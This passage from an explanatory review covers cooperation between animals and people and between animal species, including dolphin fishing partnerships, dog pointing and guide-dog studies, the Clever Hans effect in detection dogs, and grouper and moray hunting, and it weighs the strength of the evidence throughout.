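Joint fishing at Laguna became less frequent between 2007 and 2018, even though the number of dolphins stayed about the same. The fishers in the later interviews also had less experience working with dolphins. Over the same years, the regional industrial fleet caught fewer mullet for the same effort, which suggests the stock was shrinking.

Cantor and colleagues built these trends into a simulation. In the model, a shortage of mullet makes joint fishing less frequent, which exposes more dolphins to illegal nets. As cooperative dolphins become rarer, fishers have less reason to wait for them, so joint fishing declines further. The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times over 100 simulated years.

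If the mullet stock stays constant, the partnership survives. If it declines slowly, more of the dolphins that don't cooperate die in nets, but working with fishers still partly protects the others. The partnership disappears within 40 to 60 years only in the worst case, where the stock crashes and fishers quickly give up. Cantor told Scientific American that the interactions might disappear in 50 to 60 years "if things continue the way they are", but the paper gives a similar timescale only if the stock crashes.

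The researchers also simulated two remedies for a crash: removing illegal nets and giving fishers incentives to keep working with dolphins, perhaps through a higher price for their fish. Neither was enough alone, but the partnership survived when the model included both.

Parts of the forecast are weakly supported. The frequency of joint fishing was closely correlated with the industrial catch (r = 0.86), but this is based on only eight years of data, and two things that decline over the same period will often be correlated even if neither causes the other. The model also assumes that cooperation itself improves survival, which the comparison between groups of dolphins cannot prove.

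More recent interviews give only weak evidence that people are losing interest. *Changes in the users of the social-ecological system* (Cantor and Santos-Silva, 2025) examines how the fishers at Laguna have changed. The team interviewed 188 fishers between 2008 and 2024, according to Oceanbites' *A Story of Fishers and Dolphins in Southern Brazil*. At beaches open to outsiders, people seemed to depend slightly less on dolphins and to learn less from their families, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. Fishers at more secluded sites continued to rely on dolphins for food and income.

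A partnership with so few animals could also end through bad luck. Cram and colleagues note that only some dolphins cooperate and that they learn the habit from others, while honeyguides appear to have an innate urge to guide. The loss of a single good dolphin could seriously affect the fishers, whereas honey-hunters would hardly notice the death of one bird.

### Myanmar, where fishers call the dolphins

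On the Ayeyarwady (formerly Irrawaddy) River in Myanmar, people ask the dolphins to join them. Tun describes the practice in *Castnet Fishing with the Help of Irrawaddy Dolphin, Orcaella brevirostris, In Myanmar*, which covers a 74-kilometre stretch where 51 fishers from six villages worked with about 21 dolphins.

Two fishers go out in a small boat. When they see dolphins, they tap the side of the boat with a wooden pin, make a guttural sound and rattle the lead weights on their net. The dolphins may ignore them and swim on. If the dolphins turn back, they herd fish towards the boat and the bank, and one of them waves its half-submerged tail strongly sideways when it is time to throw the net. The dolphins eat fish while herding and catch others that escape the net. The session ends when the dolphins leave or the fishers stop signalling.

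Tun lists six signals from fishers and eight from dolphins. A fisher chops at the water with a paddle to show that the crew isn't ready or to ask where the dolphin is, and the dolphin may surface in reply. Fishers scrape the water to ask the dolphin to move along the river and wait. A strong tail wave from the dolphin means a large school or big fish, and a weak one means small fish or a school that the dolphin can't control well.

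If these meanings are right, the Myanmar partners use a much richer set of signals than the ones at Laguna, with requests, replies and some information about quantity. But the meanings come from watching the hunts and interviewing fishers. A dolphin might wave its tail harder just because a large school is harder to drive, which would make the movement a cue rather than a signal. The fishers certainly intend their tapping as a signal, but showing that dolphins respond to it in particular would take a playback experiment like those with honeyguides. Tun notes that nobody had yet studied the underwater sounds scientifically.

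It is also unclear whether the extra signals help people catch more. Smith and colleagues analysed 776 casts at one fishing ground and found that the catch per cast with dolphins was about twice that without them in 2006 and three times in 2007, mostly because fewer nets came up empty. The gain at Laguna was similar, but the two places have different fish and fishing methods, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the extra signals.

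In Myanmar the main threat comes from people outside the partnership. Illegal fishing crews stun fish with electric current, which can also kill dolphins. Tun writes that electric fishing has made the dolphins harder to call and that even engine noise now makes them flee in panic. A fisherman quoted by NZCity remembers dolphins coming straight away when the river was quiet. The dolphins may have learned that boats are dangerous. If so, honest fishers are losing their partners because of what other people do. Gillnets are another danger, accounting for 12 of the 26 dolphin deaths reported between 2001 and 2013.

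There is little recent evidence from Myanmar. The Star's *Century-old cooperation* (2026) describes the partnership as still active, but the Myanmar news outlet DVB reports that the river's dolphins were last counted in June 2020, when there were 79. Frontier Myanmar's *Conservation breakdown imperils Myanmar’s Irrawaddy dolphins* says that conservation work stopped after the 2021 coup and that illegal fishing has reportedly increased. Conservationists told Frontier Myanmar that fighting has made it unsafe to travel north of Mingun, where the stretch of river in which dolphins and fishers cooperate begins. Nobody has been able to check how many of the dolphins that answer the fishers' calls are still alive.

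## Experiments and working records with dogs

Dogs are much easier to study than wild dolphins or honeyguides. Researchers can test hundreds of them, control what the human partner does and find out how each animal grew up. Dogs also do jobs that depend on close coordination with one person, such as guiding someone who is blind or searching for explosives. But people choose which dogs to breed, and they train the working dogs, so it is hard to tell how much of a dog's cooperation comes from the dog itself and how much from the people who bred and trained it.

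### Following a pointing finger

In the standard test of how well dogs read people, an experimenter hides food under one of two cups without letting the dog see which. The experimenter then points at the cup with the food, and the dog chooses. A dog that guessed would find the food half the time. Researchers also run trials without pointing, to check that the dogs aren't finding the food by smell.

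Early results made dogs look exceptional. In 2002, researchers gave 11 dogs and 11 chimpanzees an obvious cue by reaching towards the container that held food, looking at it and marking it with a wooden block. Nine dogs and two chimpanzees used the cue to find the food. The researchers then compared seven adult dogs with seven wolves raised by people, and the dogs did better with every gesture. The two species did equally well on a memory test, so the dogs weren't simply better at every test run by a person. Puppies as young as nine weeks could also follow a combined look and point, whether they lived with a family or had spent nearly all their time with littermates. The researchers concluded that domestication had selected dogs for skill at communicating with people.

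Later work suggests that wolves can acquire the skill but take longer than dogs. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* used a harder test, in which the person points briefly from further away. Four-month-old dogs did better than chance, but wolves of the same age did not. Adult wolves did as well as adult dogs. Each group had only seven or eight animals, but the result makes it less likely that domestication created the ability from nothing.

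Smithsonian magazine's *Puppies Are Born Ready to Communicate With Humans* describes a much larger study of puppies, published in 2021. Emily Bray and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested 375 retriever puppies, mostly eight to ten weeks old, from an organisation that breeds service dogs. A researcher either pointed at the right cup or placed a yellow block in front of it. The puppies chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 49% with no gesture to follow. They did no better on the last trials than on the first, so they were probably not learning the answer during the test. Using the organisation's pedigrees, the researchers estimated that genes accounted for more than 40% of the variation between puppies in the pointing task.

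In *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, Cimarelli and Range (2022) accept that the scores are heritable but doubt that they measure a social skill. The experimenter kept a finger close to the cup until the puppy chose, so a puppy could succeed by going to whatever had caught its attention. Wolf puppies and goats can also pass this version of the test. Some puppies may have scored well because they had longer attention spans, which could be heritable too. The puppies had also already met humans every day, and their breeders were supposed to start early stimulation exercises when the puppies were five days old.

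The ManyDogs Project, an international consortium, then ran a single version of the test at 20 sites in eight countries. *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter pointed across their own body at the correct cup for two seconds and withdrew the hand before the dog set off. In one condition, the experimenter looked at the dog and said its name and "look!". In the other, the experimenter looked at the floor and cleared their throat. Each dog had eight trials in each condition.

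Dogs hardly followed a person's pointing gesture in *ManyDogs 1* (ManyDogs Project, Espinosa and colleagues, 2023). The 455 dogs chose correctly 53% of the time when the person used eye contact and speech, and 52% of the time without them. Guessing would give an average of four correct choices out of eight, and the dogs averaged about 4.2. Most dogs favoured one side, wherever the person pointed.

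The researchers suspect that this kind of pointing is hard for dogs to notice, especially as the experimenter did not look at the cup. That can't be the whole explanation, because dogs in two earlier studies chose correctly about 70% of the time with a similar gesture, even though the experimenter also didn't look at the cup and held the finger four times as far away. Those studies tested only 15 and 46 dogs, and journals are more likely to publish small studies if they find an effect. The ManyDogs researchers reduced the risk of this bias by committing to their methods before collecting data. But their tests took place during the pandemic, when some experimenters wore masks and many dogs seemed anxious, and about a third of the 704 dogs tested did not finish.

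The ManyDogs result is good evidence that dogs do not automatically understand a pointing hand. It is weaker evidence about how well a dog understands someone it lives with, who can repeat the gesture, walk towards the object and learn what the dog notices. Like the learners in the signalling games, a working team can develop a code this way, and it has months or years to do so.

### Who leads when wolves and dogs pull a rope

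A good partner also has to coordinate its actions with the other's. In *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* (2019), Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues tested this with 15 wolves and 12 dogs at a research centre in Austria. People had raised both species in the same way from an early age. Each animal worked with the trainer it got on with best.

A trainer and an animal had to pull opposite ends of a rope at the same time to bring a tray of food within reach. If only one pulled, the rope came loose. The trainer could not talk to the animal, look at it or gesture to it. If the animal had not pulled within three seconds of the trainer taking hold of the rope, the trainer pulled anyway. In a second experiment, most of the animals that had mastered this task had to work with the trainer on two trays ten metres apart.

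| Measure | Wolves | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials solved with one tray | 61.5% | 49% |
| Animals that took the person's end of the rope at least once | 14 of 15 | 2 of 12 |
| Trials in which the pair solved both trays | 76% | 67% |
| Trials in which the animal led the way to the second tray | 60% | 35% |
| Trials in which the animal followed when the person led | 42% | 70% |

The differences in success could easily be due to chance, but wolves tended to lead and dogs to follow. When the person reached the tray first and took the wolf's preferred end of the rope, the wolf often tried to take it back. The person then refused to continue. Because the wolves got no food when this happened, they gradually learned to let the person keep that end, much as the theory of partner choice would predict.

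Range and colleagues propose that domestication made dogs more deferential, which reduced conflict over food and made it safer to live and work with them. They think the underlying ability to cooperate came from wolves. This fits other results from the same centre. In *A task-experienced partner does not help dogs be as successful as wolves* (2018), Marshall-Pescini, Basin and Range describe how wolves consistently outperformed dogs when each worked with its own species. The dogs did worse mainly because one would stay away from the rope while the other used it. Deference to a stronger partner can therefore prevent cooperation as well as help it.

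The evidence that dogs defer to people is stronger than the evidence about where that deference came from. The wolves and dogs were raised similarly, which makes an inherited difference likely, but the two-tray experiment included only seven of each, all at one centre. The dogs may also have followed the trainers because they were predictable and had always treated them well. The rope test shows that an animal can cooperate successfully with people without being submissive, if people have raised it from infancy.

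### How a guide dog and its handler share the work

A guide dog cannot always defer to its handler, because the handler needs it to act on things the handler can't see. People with guide dogs walk faster and take more direct routes than people who use a long cane, according to research summarised in *Towards Robotic Companions* (2024). People who apply for and get a dog may have been more mobile to begin with, which would exaggerate the dogs' apparent benefit.

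*System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022), a study of real guide-dog teams for robot designers, describes how the handler keeps a mental map of the route, tells the dog when to turn and decides when to cross a street. The dog steers around chairs, trees and people. For *GuideNav* (2025), another robotics project, researchers walked blindfolded with trained dogs and recorded which problems the dog handled, such as finding the pavement, and which needed human judgement, such as deciding whether a street was safe to cross.

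Much of the communication between a guide dog and its handler goes through the handle of the harness. The handle is rigid, so the handler can feel the dog slow down, turn or stop, which would be hard with a soft leash. The handler walks beside the dog's hindquarters, so that when the dog stops at a kerb, the handler can find the edge with one foot. Some of the dog's movements are trained signals, and others are just part of walking. Handlers have to learn to use both. Simone, Mondémé and Galatolo studied the lessons in which blind people learn to address and interact with their dogs.

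Guide dogs and their blind owners take turns leading. Researchers followed pairs in Britain and Hungary on half-hour walks and noted whether the person or the dog started each action. The lead could change from one action to the next, and neither partner kept it for long. The dogs more often started moves to avoid an obstacle or step up. The researchers also set up an obstacle course for guide dogs with their blind owners and for pet dogs with blindfolded owners. They saw some of the same patterns in both groups and suggested that domestication had selected dogs for the ability to take turns leading.

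This need not conflict with the rope experiment, in which dogs led less than wolves. A dog that usually waits for a person can still go first around a tree, particularly if its training has rewarded it for doing so. Guide-dog schools also limit how far a dog may take the initiative. In *Anticipation* (2023), the American school Pilot Dogs advises handlers to prevent their dogs from acting without a command in most situations. An exception is when the handler needs help finding a particular place, such as a shop entrance.

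### Refusing an unsafe command

Guide dogs are trained to refuse commands that would put the handler in danger, which trainers call "intelligent disobedience". The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* gives as examples commands to cross against traffic or step off a subway platform. The dog refuses only that command, and the handler still chooses the destination and directs the journey.

At a crossing, this works because the partners have different information. A dog can't read traffic lights, as the Israel Guide Dog Center's *How does a dog know when to cross the street?* explains, so the handler listens to the traffic and gives the command to go forward. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) makes the handler responsible for working out the type of junction, the timing of the lights and whether there is a turn arrow, and the dog responsible for taking evasive action if a car comes.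 *See Spot Guide* (2024), which compares a guide dog with a walking robot, describes the dog as disobeying when it understands something about the surroundings that the handler doesn't, such as a speeding car or a sudden drop.

To refuse usefully, the dog has to recognise the command, notice the danger and connect the two, so that it refuses only the dangerous step. It doesn't need to know where the handler is going or why. The handler has to know that a refusal probably means danger rather than distraction. Pilot Dogs tells handlers to enter every street expecting that the dog may have to react to a car at any moment. A handler who mistook a sudden stop for stubbornness and pulled the dog forward would lose the benefit of its better eyesight.

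The dog's refusals can be worth heeding even if most of them are mistaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one command in 100 is unsafe, and that the dog refuses 90% of unsafe commands and 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 commands, it refuses nine of the ten unsafe ones and about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so only about 15% of its refusals are justified. But a mistaken refusal causes only a short wait. The handler should heed the dog if an accident is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a needless wait, and being hit by a car is much worse than that.

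But most refusals in this example would seem pointless to the handler, who might be tempted to override them. The gain also depends on the two partners making different mistakes. The dog may still see a quiet electric car that the handler can't hear. If a parked lorry hides the car and muffles its sound, both may miss it, and then having two partners makes the crossing no safer.

The dog also has little to gain from giving a false warning or withholding a true one, because it is standing next to the handler and would be hit by the same car. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the bias, or difference between the partners' interests, is close to zero. A dog could still refuse because it was tired or afraid, but training and familiarity help the handler notice this.

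*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the situation mathematically, with a human leader who gives instructions and a follower who knows more about the hazards. The follower's best strategy lets the pair reach the goal without harm if a safe path exists, and still prevents harm if none does. The game assumes that the surroundings stay the same, a large simplification for a busy street, where a safe step can become dangerous within seconds. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) proposes similar refusals for AI teammates.

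### Clever Hans and the detection dog

A guide dog has to act on what it sees even when its handler believes something different. A detection dog needs the same independence, because a search adds little if the dog only reflects what its handler already suspects. The classic warning is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people questioning him.

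In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, seems to have been honest, and Hans could often answer when other people asked the questions. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by varying what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans usually got the answer right if the questioner knew it, and usually failed if the questioner did not or was out of sight. People bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up a little when the count reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw them straighten.

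These movements were cues, because nobody made them to inform the horse. Hans was very good at reading people, which is the skill the pointing test is meant to measure. People mistakenly credited him with knowing arithmetic, when the questioner had done all of it. Von Osten could not have discovered this by asking more questions himself, since he knew the answers.

Lisa Lit and two colleagues at the University of California, Davis, tested whether something similar happens with detection dogs. In 2011, they reported an experiment with 18 dogs trained to find drugs, explosives or both, each working with its usual handler. The teams made 144 short searches of areas that contained no drugs or explosives. The researchers falsely told the handlers that pieces of paper in some places marked a target scent. They also hid food and toys as decoys for the dogs.

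Every alert was therefore a false alarm, but the handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of the 144 searches. They reported more alerts at the places marked with paper than at the places with hidden food or toys, so the handlers' beliefs affected where they reported alerts more than the dogs' interests did.

The experiment cannot show how this happened. The handlers decided when a dog had alerted, so some may have unconsciously prompted their dogs, while others may have mistaken an ordinary sniff or pause for an alert. The researchers had also led the handlers to expect targets, which may have produced more false alarms than a routine search would. No search contained a real target, so the experiment could not measure how well the dogs detect drugs or explosives. Detection-dog trainers have raised similar objections. These objections limit how far the false-alarm rate applies to real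 police work, but they do not explain why so many of the alerts occurred where the paper was.

Handlers can misread their dogs because alerts are not always clear. Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* said that they often have to interpret subtle or ambiguous behaviour using their experience of that particular dog. One contrasted dogs with a firearm, which works the same way whoever is holding it. According to *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, the team may miss an explosive if the handler fails to report an alert, and a false alert can set off an unnecessary emergency or lead to an improper search.

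Unintended cues can make a dog's alert much less informative, as an invented example shows. Suppose an officer suspects certain cars of carrying drugs and is right about 30% of them. If a dog works independently of the officer and alerts to 90% of the cars with drugs and 10% of the clean ones, an alert raises the chance that a car has drugs from 30% to 79%. If the officer's small movements reveal the suspicion and the dog alerts to 60% of the clean cars instead of 10%, an alert raises the chance only to 39%. If the dog alerted to every car the officer suspected, the chance would stay at 30%, because an alert would add no information.

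The leak could go unnoticed in training. If the handler knows where the trainer has hidden the sample, a dog that follows the handler will find it every time and look like an excellent detector. The remedy is to make sure, as Pfungst did, that the person with the animal doesn't know the answer, and to include searches with nothing to find.

Changing handlers to solve the problem would have drawbacks. Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018), in *You Are Not My Handler!*, tested nine detection dogs and found them more accurate and less distracted with a familiar handler than with an unfamiliar one. Familiarity could help the handler recognise the dog's real alerts, but also make it easier for the dog to pick up on what the handler expects.

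Dogs don't pick up every unintended cue, though. At eight of the ManyDogs sites, some of the people holding the dogs had seen where the food was, against the instructions. Dogs did no better at those sites than at the others. This is only mildly reassuring, because the dogs paid little attention even to deliberate pointing.

### What dogs get in return

Dogs have done far better than wolves in numbers, with hundreds of millions of dogs in the world and probably only a few hundred thousand wolves. Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010), in *What did domestication do to dogs?*, attribute people's tolerance of dogs largely, and perhaps entirely, to how dogs behave. If they are right, responsiveness to people has helped dogs as a species get a great deal of food and shelter.

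The benefit to an individual dog is harder to assess. Biologists usually measure the gains from mutualism in survival and offspring. About 77% of the dogs tested for ManyDogs had been neutered, and 90% lived in private homes. A neutered pet may eat well and see a vet, but it can no longer reproduce. The evolutionary gains go to the dogs that people choose for breeding. Range and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet shown that cooperation between dogs and people benefits both, despite the many examples of dogs helping people.

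Training a guide dog takes about two years and $40,000, according to *Towards Robotic Companions*. This gives a school a strong reason to look after the dog's health during its working life. That reason weakens when the dog becomes too old to work, and it would weaken for all guide dogs if a robot could do the job for less, as it did for working horses when engines replaced them. A dog's treatment then depends on affection, custom and law, which can protect it well, though the dog has no way to insist on them.

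In the bargaining models, a partner's share depends partly on what it could get elsewhere. A wolf that stopped following hunters could go on hunting with its pack, but a retriever bred to live indoors has almost no alternative to depending on people, who bred it that way. They decide what the dog eats, what work it does, whether it breeds and often when it dies. The dog can still work badly or refuse to learn, though people also decide what happens to dogs that fail. About half the dogs that enter service-dog training do not complete it, according to Smithsonian magazine, and a survey of guide-dog users found that around a quarter of matches between a person and a dog were unsuccessful.

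Selection of this kind also makes dogs weaker evidence about cooperation between independent parties. For thousands of years, people have bred from the animals that suited them, trained some of the descendants with rewards, and removed many of those that did not work out. The successful teams that remain show how well two species can coordinate when one has shaped the other, but not whether partners who were free to leave would have reached the same arrangement, or whether the dog would have accepted it. A guide dog's refusal at the kerb also results from this process, because people decided which commands the dog should refuse.

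The objection applies less to questions about communication. A rigid handle, a few commands and a sudden stop are enough to get a blind person safely through a city, however the dog learned to use them. But the dog and handler can manage with so few signals on the street only because of long training beforehand, so counting those signals understates how much communication the partnership needed to get started.

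Free-ranging dogs, which live in streets and villages, come closer to being independent because no owner controls their daily lives, although they often depend on human food. *Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity* tested whether they would follow a person's pointing. Pups followed it most readily, and tended to do so even when the person had proved unreliable. Adults were more likely to follow again if the last attempt had got them food. This is a simple form of partner choice. Because these dogs can walk away from a person who gives them little, their behaviour is better evidence of what a partnership is worth to them than the behaviour of dogs on a lead.

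## Cooperation between species without humans

Some groupers hunt with eels, though nobody bred or trained them to. Partnerships between wild animals avoid the main problem with the evidence from dogs, which is that one partner controls the other's breeding. They also help to show how much cooperation is possible without language or customs about payment.

In *The ecology and evolution of cues and signals in animal interspecies cooperation*, Dunkley, Cantor and colleagues (2026) list the cases they know of in which untrained wild animals both coordinate and exchange information with another species. They include only partners that respond to each other in real time, which excludes, for example, birds of several species that mob a hawk together. The list has only 12 kinds of partnership, two of which are between people and animals (honeyguides and dolphins).

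Some of the other partnerships need very little communication. Certain shrimps share their burrows with gobies, which are small fish. Outside the burrow, the shrimp keeps its antennae on the goby. When danger approaches, the goby flicks its tail and the shrimp retreats. This contact, like the handle of a guide dog's harness, lets one partner feel when the other has noticed something.

### How groupers recruit moray eels

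The roving coral grouper is a large reef fish that hunts by day in open water, so its prey hide in the coral. Giant morays hunt mostly at night by slipping through crevices, and the best way to escape one is to swim into open water. When the two hunt together, prey that flee from one are exposed to the other.

*Interspecific Communicative and Coordinated Hunting between Groupers and Giant Moray Eels* (Bshary, Hohner and colleagues, 2006) is based on about 400 hours of following 14 groupers in the Egyptian Red Sea. A grouper would swim up to a resting moray and rapidly shake its head a few centimetres from the eel's. The moray often came out, and the two swam off across the reef. The researchers also gave six groupers a fish and watched them for two hours. None signalled to a moray in that time, although all six did in other sessions, so the signal seems to depend on hunger.

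Groupers use a second signal when prey escapes into a crevice. They hang head-down over the spot and shake their heads. *Referential gestures in fish collaborative hunting* (Vail, Manica and Bshary, 2013) analysed 34 of these headstands from the Red Sea observations. It also reports that coral trout, close relatives of the grouper, do the same on the Great Barrier Reef when hunting with octopuses. The table shows how often potential partners responded to the signal, compared with similar occasions without it.

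| Signal | Partner's response | With the signal | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouper's head shake | Moray joins the hunt | 70 of 120 | 11 of 38 |
| Grouper's headstand | Moray starts to move | 14 of 24 | 11 of 38 |
| Grouper's headstand | Napoleon wrasse arrives within five minutes | 12 of 23 | 6 of 74 |
| Coral trout's headstand | Octopus approaches | 4 of 5 | 1 of 16 |

These are observations, not playback experiments, and the fish chose when to signal. A grouper might shake its head mainly at morays that already look alert, which would make the signal seem more effective than it is. The wrasse figures are the most convincing because both columns cover groupers waiting where prey had just escaped, so the chase can't explain why wrasses came more often to the groupers that signalled.

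Vail and colleagues argue that the headstand is a referential gesture, a signal that directs another animal's attention to a particular thing, as pointing does. Part of their evidence is that groupers seem to wait for an audience. On seven occasions a grouper stayed above the hiding place for two to 25 minutes before signalling, and on six of them another predator inspected the hiding place within a minute of the signal.

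The grouper's signal failed in 11 hunts, with the moray either staying where it was or going the wrong way. In nine of these, the grouper swam over to the moray, repeated the recruiting signal and headed back towards the crevice, and in four it seemed to try to push the eel in the right direction. Only one of the nine attempts brought the moray to the crevice. Researchers lack this kind of evidence of persistence for the dolphins at Laguna.

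A distinctive movement near a partner is not enough to show that an animal is signalling. Researchers had described a fin display in zebra lionfish as an invitation to hunt. In *No evidence for conspecific recruitment for cooperative hunting in lionfish Pterois miles* (Sarhan and Bshary, 2021), lionfish of a related species often made the same movement in the laboratory but did not direct it at the other fish. The movement seemed to be just a way of swimming in a confined space.

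### Who gains from the hunt

Groupers caught nearly five times as many fish an hour with a moray (0.19) as without one (0.04). These rates come from only 16 catches, six of them with a moray. Groupers may also seek out morays when they are hungriest or have just cornered a fish, so some of the difference could come from the groupers hunting harder.

Morays caught five fish on the joint hunts. The researchers never saw a moray catch anything alone by day. But morays normally hunt at night, and nobody has checked whether those that hunt by day then catch less at night.

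The two species do not bargain over the catch. Whichever fish catches the prey immediately swallows it whole, and observers saw no aggression between partners in almost 32 hours of association. Bshary and colleagues call this a by-product mutualism because each fish hunts for itself, much as it would alone, and happens to help the other by being there.

When hunting partners each catch half of the prey, both benefit only if together they catch more than twice as much as either could alone. The groupers' catch rates suggest that they easily meet this condition.

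### Whether coral trout choose the better partner

Wild morays differ in how willing they are to join a hunt, so a trout that could tell them apart would catch more. In *Fish choose appropriately when and with whom to collaborate* (2014), Vail, Manica and Bshary tested this ability by giving captive coral trout a life-size plastic moray to recruit and a model prey fish that was either in the open or hidden where only the moray could reach it.

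The trout recruited the moray in 83% of the trials where they needed it, according to the University of Cambridge. From the first day, they recruited it far more often when the prey was hidden than when it was exposed (Yong, 2014, *When Your Prey's in a Hole and You Don't Have a Pole*).

The researchers then gave six trout a choice between a moray that went after the prey and one that didn't help, with six trials a day for two days. The trout chose the two morays equally often on the first day, but chose the helpful one more than three times as often on the second. A few good and bad experiences were therefore enough for them to pick the better partner.

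In an earlier experiment, chimpanzees that needed a partner to help pull in a tray of food did about as well as the trout. This doesn't mean trout are as clever as chimpanzees. Vail told Yong that the trout were doing something they had practised all their lives, whereas the chimpanzees had been trained to pull ropes but were still fairly new to it. The trout test also lasted only two days, so it can't show whether a trout would remember a bad partner a month later.

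### Who leads an octopus hunt

The day octopus hunts by reaching into crevices or spreading its arms over a piece of coral, and several kinds of fish gather to catch prey that escapes. Biologists mostly assumed that the octopus led and the fish followed, perhaps to the octopus's detriment. In *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues (2024) tested this by filming 13 hunts with two cameras and reconstructing each animal's path in three dimensions.

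When one animal moved away from another and the second followed, this counted as a "pull" by the first. If the first animal gave up and came back, this counted as an "anchor" by the second, which had stopped the move by staying put.

Goatfish, which range widely for prey, did most of the pulling, and octopuses did most of the anchoring. The researchers conclude that the fish explore and determine where the group might go, while the octopus decides whether and when the group moves. They call the octopus the overall leader because it had the highest total of pulls and anchors. That ranking gives pulls and anchors equal weight. By the usual measure, which counts only pulls, the goatfish would be the leaders.

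The octopus can veto the fish's route, probably because the fish can't flush out hidden prey without it. Honey-hunters can similarly veto a honeyguide's route. But the movement tracks don't show why a fish moved as it did. A goatfish that turned back may have been waiting for the octopus, or may have found nothing to eat.

The mix of species also affected how groups moved. Blacktip groupers are ambush hunters that spend much of their time nearly still. In groups without them, animals tried to lead the others about as often but succeeded more often, and the group travelled further.

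Octopuses sometimes punch nearby fish. Sampaio and colleagues interpret this as a way of controlling partners, and Dunkley and colleagues note that the targets include fish that do not look for prey themselves. If punching makes these fish contribute more or drives them away, it would be punishment. But Dunkley and colleagues list its function as unknown, and an octopus could also punch a fish just to get it away from food. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare what fish do after a punch with what they do otherwise.

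### How clients keep cleaner fish honest

Cleaner wrasse and the fish they clean have a sharper conflict of interest than partners in a joint hunt, who both want the prey caught. The wrasse eat parasites off larger "client" fish, but they also bite off the client's mucus, which benefits the cleaner at the client's expense. The client can respond by leaving or by chasing the cleaner.

These responses seem to restrain the cleaners. Dunkley and colleagues cite work from 2002 in which cleaners exploited clients more when the clients did not behave as usual. A client that sees another client chase a cleaner can also avoid that cleaner, so a cleaner that cheats in public could lose several clients at once. This would explain a 2011 finding, cited by Vail and colleagues, that cleaner wrasse cooperate more in front of an audience.

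Leaving works best when another cleaner is nearby, and clients with that choice do get better service. A client with only one cleaner in reach can still chase it. Chasing also requires almost no memory, because the cleaner that cheated is still there. A honeyguide is in a much weaker position, because the hunter has gone by the time the bird finds out what is left.

Cleaners also have to avoid being eaten, because some of their clients are predators. Cleaner wrasse touch these clients with a dancing movement more often than harmless ones, apparently to show that they are worth more as cleaners than as a meal. The predator could eat the cleaner but gains by sparing it, at least while the predator has parasites to remove.

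Outsiders can damage this trust. Some blennies look like cleaner wrasse and bite the clients that approach them, so real cleaners nearby get fewer visits. Electric fishing may be doing similar harm to honest fishers in Myanmar.

One partner can also manipulate the other even when both benefit. Some ants protect aphids from predators in return for honeydew, the sugary liquid that aphids excrete. The ants can use chemicals to stop the aphids from moving away. Some butterfly caterpillars feed ants in return for protection, and their secretions can alter the ants' movement, aggression and levels of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. The fact that a partner stays is therefore weak evidence that it is free to leave.

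### What these cases share with the human ones

In the hunting cases, with or without people, each partner mostly does what it was already good at, and the partners cooperate by doing it at the right place and time. They therefore have less to tell each other. A grouper does not have to tell a moray how to search a crevice, just as a honeyguide does not have to tell people how to open a nest.

These partnerships are rare, which is puzzling if so little communication is enough. Dunkley and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that it is hard to coordinate in real time with a species whose senses are different. Bshary and colleagues put more weight on disputes over the catch. They argue that a hyena and a cheetah could probably catch more together, but would then have to settle who ate first.

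The grouper's success with a simple head shake suggests that communication is often the smaller obstacle. Human partnerships with honeyguides and killer whales also fit the second explanation, because the people and the animals wanted different parts of the catch. But neither explanation fits every case. Off the Pacific coast of Canada, killer whales use the echolocation clicks of white-sided dolphins to find large salmon. The dolphins can't swallow a fish that big, but they eat scraps after the whales break it up. The two species have no known signal, and they feed on the same fish.

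These partnerships resemble human–animal cooperation least in the power one partner has over the other. An octopus can't breed goatfish, confine them or clear their reef, as people can with other animals. *Fishy Cooperation* (de Waal, 2006) describes how research on animals has challenged the idea of a single ladder of intelligence with humans at the top. The grouper and moray would be hard to rank on such a ladder, since each is better at one kind of hunting and each can feed itself. Their brains are also alike in some relevant ways. According to Bshary (2014), a network of brain regions involved in learning and social behaviour is much the same across vertebrates. But cooperation does not require similar brains, since octopuses cooperate with fish despite about 550 million years of separate evolution.

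These hunters also can't invent replacements for their partners. The captive trout readily recruited plastic eels and soon preferred whichever one worked, which suggests that they would replace a live moray if they could make a substitute.

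## Historical records of partnerships that ended

Biologists can run experiments or follow known animals only where a partnership still exists, so most of the evidence comes from surviving partnerships. These are remnants of something once far more widespread, according to Current Conservation's *How we can safeguard rare cases of cooperation between people*. Relying on them can mislead researchers. For example, none of the honeyguide studies found a place where small rewards had ended the partnership, but if the birds somewhere had given up because people left them too little wax, there would have been no partnership there to study.

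According to van der Wal and colleagues, a partnership needs a willing person, a willing animal, a suitable environment, and knowledge on each side that fits the other's. Partnerships that ended can show what happens when one of these is missing, which surviving partnerships can't because they have all four. But the ended partnerships are also a selected sample, because an ending that involved a killing and a named animal is more likely to be recorded than one in which the last few people who knew the skill grew old.

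### The orcas of Twofold Bay

Twofold Bay is a deep natural harbour beside the town of Eden, in south-eastern Australia. Commercial whaling started there in 1828, and Cram and colleagues date the cooperation between whalers and orcas from about 1830. *Ancestry testing of “Old Tom,” a killer whale central to mutualistic interactions* (Reeves, Totterdell and colleagues, 2023) dates the first written record to 1844 and reconstructs how the hunts worked from journals, newspapers and other accounts.

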